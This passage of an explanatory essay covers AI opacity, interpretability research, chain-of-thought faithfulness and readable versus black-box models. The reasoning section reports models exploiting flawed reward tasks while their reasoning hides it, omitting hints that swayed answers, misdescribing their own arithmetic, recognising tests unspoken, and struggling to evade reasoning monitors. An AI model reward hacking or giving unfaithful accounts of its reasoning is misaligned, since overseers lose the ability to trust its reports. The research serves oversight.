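However, those drivers, like Ashby's engineer with the sealed box, can learn only from the inputs and outputs. A driver might notice that fares go up when it rains, but would find it much harder to tell from their own fares whether the company pays another group of drivers less. People may need technical information to find out whether they have something to complain about, even though it doesn't settle what would be fair.

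### Mystery combined with accuracy

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) criticises the habit of describing deep learning as both magical and extremely accurate. The title alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who called the modern world disenchanted because people believed that they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation too, but even experts describe it as magic. Campolo and Crawford use three case studies to argue that this description protects the makers of these systems. The accuracy gives institutions a reason to use a system, and if it does harm, the mystery lets its makers say they could not have known it would.

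**Go and chess.** In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. After its 37th move in the second game, Lee said he was "speechless", and a reporter for Wired wrote that machines were now capable of "moments of genius". DeepMind called a later program's play superhuman, and the company's chief executive compared it to chess from another dimension. Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo had trained on a huge number of earlier games and was doing mathematical optimisation. This is a useful correction to talk of genius, but it doesn't explain why the 37th move was good, and Lee could have known all about the training and still been surprised.

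**Altered images.** Researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image-recognition system then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. An attacker might do something similar to the stop signs that self-driving cars have to recognise. Campolo and Crawford attribute such hazards to a failure to understand how the systems classify things, so here they agree with Knight that opacity is itself a source of risk. They add that the hazard affects more familiar linear classifiers, which suggests that simplicity does not fully protect a system.

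In a 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tested whether a computer could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They used pictures from a US dating website where users had stated their orientation, and included only white men and women. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a standard statistical method used them to classify people as gay or straight. It classified men correctly 81% of the time and women 71%, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges recruited online.

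Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. They also said their results were consistent with the theory that prenatal hormones influence orientation. Campolo and Crawford object that accuracy is no substitute for evidence about causes. They add that a model outperforming one group of online workers is weak evidence about human abilities in general, and even weaker evidence about whether anyone should judge people's sexuality from photographs.

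The accuracy would also be less impressive in use than it sounds. Suppose the method were right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men, and 5% of men were gay. Among 10,000 men, it would correctly label 405 of the 500 gay men as gay, but it would also label 1,805 of the 9,500 straight men as gay. Fewer than one in five of the men it labelled gay would be gay. Anyone can do this calculation without knowing how the network reads a face, so a company that sold such a system could hardly claim its errors were unforeseeable.

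The study of faces fits Campolo and Crawford's theory best, because the researchers made a sensitive claim about people and relied on an accuracy figure in place of an explanation. But the three cases show how people talk about deep learning, and in none of them did a company or researcher escape liability by pleading ignorance. To show that this talk shields makers from responsibility, Campolo and Crawford would need examples of courts or regulators that accepted the excuse.

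### Whether it matters who benefits from a claim

A company may benefit if customers believe its model is too clever for anyone to understand, but it can still be true that nobody understands the model.

Interests do affect how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose an executive likes to say that nobody understands the company's model, because it makes the product sound powerful. If the executive would be 90% likely to say this whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change anyone's opinion. A listener would need evidence that doesn't depend on the executive.

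Dudley wanted to be able to explain Deep Patient because doctors would then have had more reason to trust its predictions. Campolo and Crawford quote technical papers whose authors admit that they don't know why neural networks succeed. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called deep learning "still a kind of magic". The roboticist Hod Lipson compared deep learning in Scientific American to meeting intelligent aliens whose eyes detect a fourth primary colour. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also said that developers don't understand how their own models work.

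Scientists and executives have interests too, and research on understanding models needs funding. But their admissions are consistent with experiments such as the one with the panda. Some of the admissions are getting old. Researchers can now read more of a network than they could in 2018, although in October 2026 they were still disputing how readable individual neurons are.

Critics of the phrase have a stronger case when they attack the conclusions people draw from it. Greenspan treated opacity as a limit on what regulators can do. Knight treated it as a reason to hold a technology back, the signatories of the 2023 letter as a reason to pause, and Pasquale as a possible reason for a ban. Opacity alone can't justify all of these policies, so each argument needs a further assumption about who should bear the risk while the ignorance lasts. Leaving markets alone is justified only if regulators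 must understand a market in detail before they act, and holding back deep learning only if makers must understand a machine before they sell it.

The excuse "how could we have known?" also depends on an assumption of this kind, that people are responsible only for harm they could have foreseen. The law doesn't always accept that. In many places a dog's owner has to pay for injuries the dog causes even if it has never bitten anyone before, and nobody has to explain what happened in the dog's brain. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to a company that uses a model it can't explain.

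## How much of a large language model can be read

Whether a company could have foreseen what its model did depends partly on what researchers can learn by looking inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. They can now write short descriptions of most neurons in some large language models, and they have explained a few behaviours in detail. They can't yet show that a model will never do a particular thing.

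### How researchers read a neuron

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through dozens of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it, and the final version determines which token the model predicts next. Many of these additions come from neurons, each of which multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its current value and adds the result to the residual stream.

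Researchers usually start by finding out what activates a neuron. They run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages where the neuron's value is furthest from zero. Then they use its outgoing weights to work out what it adds to the output. Finally, they set the neuron's value to zero and measure how the output changes.

The same steps work on the two-neuron XOR network, where h2 is active only if both inputs are 1. Switching h2 off raises the output for that input from 0 to 2 and doesn't change the other three outputs.

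Looking only at what activates a neuron can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't reveal this connection.

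Switching off a neuron can mislead researchers too, because the model may give the same answer even if that neuron helped produce it. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons that contributed to a fact generally represented concepts related to it, so the fact was still readable, although it was spread across many neurons.

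### Cats, cars and superposition

For several years, most researchers thought that single neurons were a poor place to start when trying to read a network. The best-known evidence was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network from Google, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it seems to respond to several unrelated things.

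Language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic had people rate the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

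The leading explanation was superposition, the overlapping of unrelated concepts. Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two neurons, whose values can be positive or negative. It could use a different pair of values for each concept:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the concept's own pair of numbers and adds the results. If only a cat is present, this gives 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the other two, so a layer that ignores negative numbers gets the right answer. But if all three are present, the values cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to read, since the first one responds to cats, cars and tax.

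*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. A network could store two concepts in two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, but the network would have as many neurons as concepts and could always tell the concepts apart. A researcher could read the concepts from the sum and difference of the two neurons' values.

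### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can read anything. Their main tool for this from 2023 was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the internal values of the first. It turns a list of values x from one place in the model into a much longer list f, whose entries researchers call features. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

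f = max(0, A·x + b)

x′ = B·f

Training adjusts the numbers in A, b and B to make this quantity as small as possible:

|x − x′|² + λ · (sum of the features)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt list. The second penalizes active features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token, and researchers set the size of the penalty with λ. They hope each feature will then stand for a single concept. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A judge who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

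But the rebuilt list is only an approximation. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a language model performs when one of the best autoencoders of the time is inserted, so that later layers receive x′ instead of x. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. That loss came from one autoencoder at one layer, and following a calculation through the model requires several. Bushnaq thought many people hadn't noticed the problem because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

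A clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects something the model learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, and the usual scores were often too crude to distinguish the resulting features from those found in trained networks. Some features in trained networks clearly do come from learning, but a high average score isn't enough to show that.

The features were also less useful than researchers had hoped. If a feature stands for a concept, increasing it should steer the model's text towards that concept. *AxBench* reported that even simple methods were better at this than sparse autoencoders, though a later paper replied that autoencoders can outperform those methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also published negative results on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A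 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards practical problems where it could measure its results.

### Tracing one answer

Researchers can also try to explain a single answer. In circuit tracing, they replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation built from features, then run one prompt through it. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later ones, remove the weak connections, and draw the rest as a diagram from the prompt's words to the answer. To test the diagram, they change a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as expected.

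Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how one of the company's models answers when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for the idea of a capital led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model had not just memorised the answer, because a memorised answer should not have changed in that way.

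With this method, though, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, while modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. They also warned that some of what they saw might come from their tools rather than from the model.

Researchers can avoid the second problem by using the model's own neurons instead of features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues on subject–verb agreement, which a model needs to write "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is". Their circuits of neurons were about as small and accurate as circuits of autoencoder features. Other researchers have found small sets of neurons that do arithmetic by rules of thumb, for example by detecting that a number is in a certain range.

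### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability start-up Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay arguing that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay caused a public dispute. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. On this account the neuron detects one feature instead of two, but that doesn't explain how the network tells cats from cars, which must involve other neurons.

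Another famous example was a circuit that Cammarata and a colleague found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained Inception v1, in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He made ordinary improvements to the design without changing the size or the training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds. They did not have more mixed neurons, which they should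 have had if superposition were a response to a lack of room.

A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each side a pole. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with public weights, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many of the apparent extra jobs were offshoots of the main one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

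The rise from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects differences in the models, tools and measures the two projects used. The newer project also counted poles rather than whole neurons. A neuron that detects boats when it is positive and tax forms when it is negative counts as two poles with one job each, rather than one neuron with two. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. He included a rough number partly because early readers felt lost without it.

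### Measurements from November

Cammarata and four colleagues tested the idea more systematically a few weeks later. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

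A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A 2.9% rise would increase a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06 and lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. That is a modest change, but Bushnaq's warning about small-looking losses applies here too. An average can also hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

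Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons and tested whether the descriptions were useful. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, is unlike most random passages. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were wrong.

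The descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active, which is when its activation matters most to the output. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic. But most had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the others.

Shone and Dunlap's results support the same conclusion. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure leaves out neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative. They measured it with the J-lens, an Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise corrupts some J-lens readings and present a better version of the technique, so the figure could change.

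In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group called inneratom-ai replied with a wider test of how few neurons a model needs. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs many more neurons for each token.

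| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, reading the labels relevant to one token would take more than three days at one label per second. In Goodfire's model, Tigges and colleagues' method keeps 7.8% of the active neurons, but that figure excludes one expert, which handles every token and which they left untouched. Including it raises the share to about 18%, though inneratom-ai found that 12% would be enough with a better method of choosing the neurons.

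None of this directly tests Cammarata's 90% estimate, because a model could need many neurons and still have readable ones. inneratom-ai has promised a separate study of the labels.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream probably uses superposition, storing extra concepts by overlapping them, because it needs compression much more than the neurons do. She expects that in neurons, interference between the overlapping concepts would produce too much noise. On her view, researchers could read each neuron separately and still find it hard to say everything the residual stream contains at a given layer.

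### Why Hilton says less than 0.01%

Several prominent researchers think Cammarata's conclusions go too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he complained it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe, thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

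Potts's remark is less persuasive since the November papers, which tested descriptions on neurons instead of only collecting examples. Hilton's figure is harder to assess because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand. But it can be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts parts that have a recognisable job, whereas Hilton is concerned with how the whole model works, which depends on what the parts do together. There are about 41 billion pairs among 286,000 neurons. Most pairs probably have little effect on each other, but a list of labels doesn't show which pairs matter.

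*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata agrees his findings aren't a full solution and that some people have taken them too far. He also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Labels, explanations and guarantees

People have already labelled neurons on a large scale. In November 2026, *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse the insides of models, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. The labels have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped in audits for hidden behaviour.

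To explain a behaviour, researchers need to know how the model's parts work together. The Dallas circuit shows this for one question, and the California test shows that the explanation is good enough to predict the effect of a change. Neither establishes that the model answers every question about capitals this way. A model might have memorised the capital of France and still work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

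Guaranteeing that a behaviour is absent is much harder, since the guarantee has to cover inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every ten million requests. A developer who tests it on a million requests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then make a billion requests, the developer should expect about 100 catastrophes.

Reading a model is more useful for finding a fault than for ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may be able to show that a model has harmful aims, "but failure to do so tells us little." An inspector who understands 90% of the neurons, or only their strong activations, can't rule out harmful behaviour produced by the other neurons or the weaker activations.

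Developers use "unlearning" to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but tests of the model's behaviour can make it look successful when it isn't. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. The models got fewer questions right, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

The Alignment Research Center is looking for a way to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic failures, even ones no one has observed. Under the plan described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behavior. From this they would calculate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically on the inputs it will probably get, then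 train it to reduce that probability. Winer calls this a "hoped-for pipeline" and lists ingredients that researchers still have to develop, including an estimation method that works for a wide range of computations.

### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text without special tools, so it seems to be a much easier way to find out why a model gave an answer. But the model generates this text too, and it may leave out a cause of the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer.

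*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Anthropic's researchers asked a model to add 36 and 59 and found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which they add 6 and 9 and carry the 1. The model hadn't used that method, and had probably picked up the description from human explanations in its training text.

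*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, they concluded that the hint had caused the change and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

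Rates from other tests can be much lower. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. If a model answers "yes" both times and gives a plausible argument for each, something other than the facts must have influenced at least one argument. They found a systematic pattern of this kind in 13% of question pairs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

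The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ widely but don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how often the reasoning mentioned a hint, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues used ordinary questions and counted one visible kind of unfaithfulness, so they would have missed a hidden influence that left both answers consistent. All these models are old by the standards of 2026, and the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

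Written reasoning is better evidence when a model can't do the task without it. A model can follow a hint about a professor without writing anything down, but for a long calculation it may need the text to keep track of intermediate results. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had trouble hiding their intentions on harder tasks like this. A developer therefore has more reason to trust the text when checking whether a model is planning something complicated than when checking whether a small prejudice influenced a loan decision.

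Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with the model's internal values. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal values in words and another copy to rebuild the list from the description. The rebuilt list can be accurate only if the description carries information about the original values. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness, even though its written output didn't mention this.

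A fluent description may also include false details, because training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the values, not for describing them accurately or readably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check the examples from the audit.

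## Whether accuracy requires an unreadable model

An institution could choose a readable model, such as a points score or a short list of rules, instead of trying to interpret a large network that nobody designed to be read. Many people expect readable models to make worse predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes "a tension between accuracy and interpretability", because the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this tension is mostly a myth for decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment. The evidence largely supports her for tables of data about people, but not for images or language.

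### Trees and forests

An early version of the claim comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, whose *Statistical Modeling* (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. The first, which he thought included 98% of statisticians, assumes a formula for how nature produces the data, then estimates the formula's parameters. The second treats nature as a black box and looks for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman belonged to the second, and complained that the first drew confident conclusions from formulas that might not fit the data.

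Breiman used decision trees to show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One of its questions was whether the case came from District N, and as he left he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

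A random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 decision trees, each trained with random variations. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow 100 trees at once.

| Task | Errors, single tree | Errors, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
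| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. The forest made about a quarter as many errors as the tree on letters but was hardly better on diabetes. The comparison also used a 1984 method of building trees. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that this method relied on rules of thumb and never searched for the best overall tree, a search that modern computers can complete in seconds or minutes. Breiman's figures are therefore better evidence about that method than about readable models in general.

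Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac disagreed with Breiman at the time. On the same data, his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

Rudin's own view comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reports that the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by showing readable models to the power company's engineers, who helped them find mistakes in the data.

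### COMPAS and a list of three rules

The best-known test case is COMPAS, a product that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10. The questions include whether the defendant's parents have ever been to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS's owner, now called Equivant, keeps the formula secret, though Wisconsin's highest court has allowed judges to consider the scores.

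In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records in the two years after they were scored. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had scored 5 or more, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

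However, a score of 5 or more was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended. Both results are possible because 51% of all black defendants and 39% of all white defendants were arrested again. An imperfect score that is equally reliable for two groups will usually flag more people in the group with more arrests, including more who would never have reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on overall accuracy or the error rates ProPublica reported.

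Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS was better than ordinary people's guesses. They gave online workers short descriptions of 1,000 defendants, with details such as sex, age and criminal record, and pooled the workers' predictions, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). They also built a simple model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that this model was right 67% of the time.

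Rudin's group trained an even more readable model on the Broward County data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a police officer might have made up, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimizes

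share of training cases it gets wrong + λ · (number of rules)

The researchers choose λ, the penalty for each extra rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) used λ = 0.005 for the comparison with COMPAS, so the algorithm would add a rule only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the training cases.

| Predictor | Accuracy | COMPAS in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled predictions of online workers | 67% | 65.2% |
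| Age and previous convictions only | 67% | 65% |
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of a few facts) | 68% | 65% |

These differences are small. In a sample of 1,000 defendants, chance typically moves an accuracy of 66% by about 1.5 points either way. None of the predictors is very accurate, either, since someone who predicted "no arrest" for everybody in ProPublica's data would be right 55% of the time.

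The last row comes from Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, who repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with similar results. In three other datasets they tested, the statistical models outperformed people. In one of these, from a south-western state, the half of the group that people ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for an existing commercial tool and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression. Courts therefore have some reason to prefer statistics to intuition, but in this study a simple formula was the best statistical option.

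A readable model that beats COMPAS doesn't prove that complex machine learning is unnecessary, because COMPAS isn't complex machine learning. Rudin says that experts designed it, and that its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company published it. It is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. A fairer test is *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020), in which Rudin's group compared readable models with black-box machine learning on six types of crime over two time spans. Several of the readable models did as well as the black boxes and were more accurate than COMPAS.

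Shorter models also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. But the rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Anyone can see which rules produce that gap, but a court would still have to decide whether to accept it.

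### Why a simple model is often good enough

Breiman noticed that different models can predict about equally well on the same dataset, which helps explain these results. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest while relying on different variables. Researchers call the models that predict about equally well on a dataset its Rashomon set, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it.

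Breiman took this as a warning to statisticians who believed their formula had revealed how nature works. Rudin is more hopeful and concludes that if many different models predict well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Her argument starts from noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the available data can't account for. Suppose 40% of 30-year-olds with two prior offences reoffend, and nothing else in the data separates them from the other 60%. Any model, even a network with a billion parameters, can do no better than predict that none of them will reoffend, which is wrong 40% of the time.

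A complex model can fit accidents in noisy training data and then do badly on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this mechanism to explain why Rashomon sets are often large for tables of data in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists under certain assumptions, including that simple functions can closely imitate complex ones. The paper also suggests a practical sign that a dataset may have a large Rashomon set, which is that many different algorithms do well on it.

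That sign isn't always present, even in tabular data. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models from six families to predict house prices in California. Only 16 had an error within 15% of the lowest, and all 16 used boosting, a method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. The 85 did not include the optimised trees that Rudin recommends, so a readable model might still have done well, but an analyst could not have assumed it would.

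### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another system learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made it low. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients because the networks had probably learned the same pattern, and might have learned other dangerous ones that nobody would discover in time.

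Rich Caruana, who had trained the networks, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used a generalized additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

risk score = f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(blood pressure) + …

The model used a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The curves can have any shape, so the risk can stay flat until a certain age and then climb steeply, which a fixed number of points per year can't express. The model was about as accurate as the less readable methods it was compared with. It also contained the asthma effect, but doctors could see it on a graph and remove it.

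Someone could have tested the neural network by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's file and comparing the two predictions, but only if they already suspected a problem with asthma. With the additive model, a doctor can look through all the curves and notice a problem that nobody had thought of. The doctor still needs some medical knowledge, since the curve doesn't show that intensive care explains the asthma result.

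### Explaining a model afterwards

Institutions that prefer a complex model often add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model gives its answer. Rudin objects that if an explanation always matched what the model computes, the institution could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which ones to trust.

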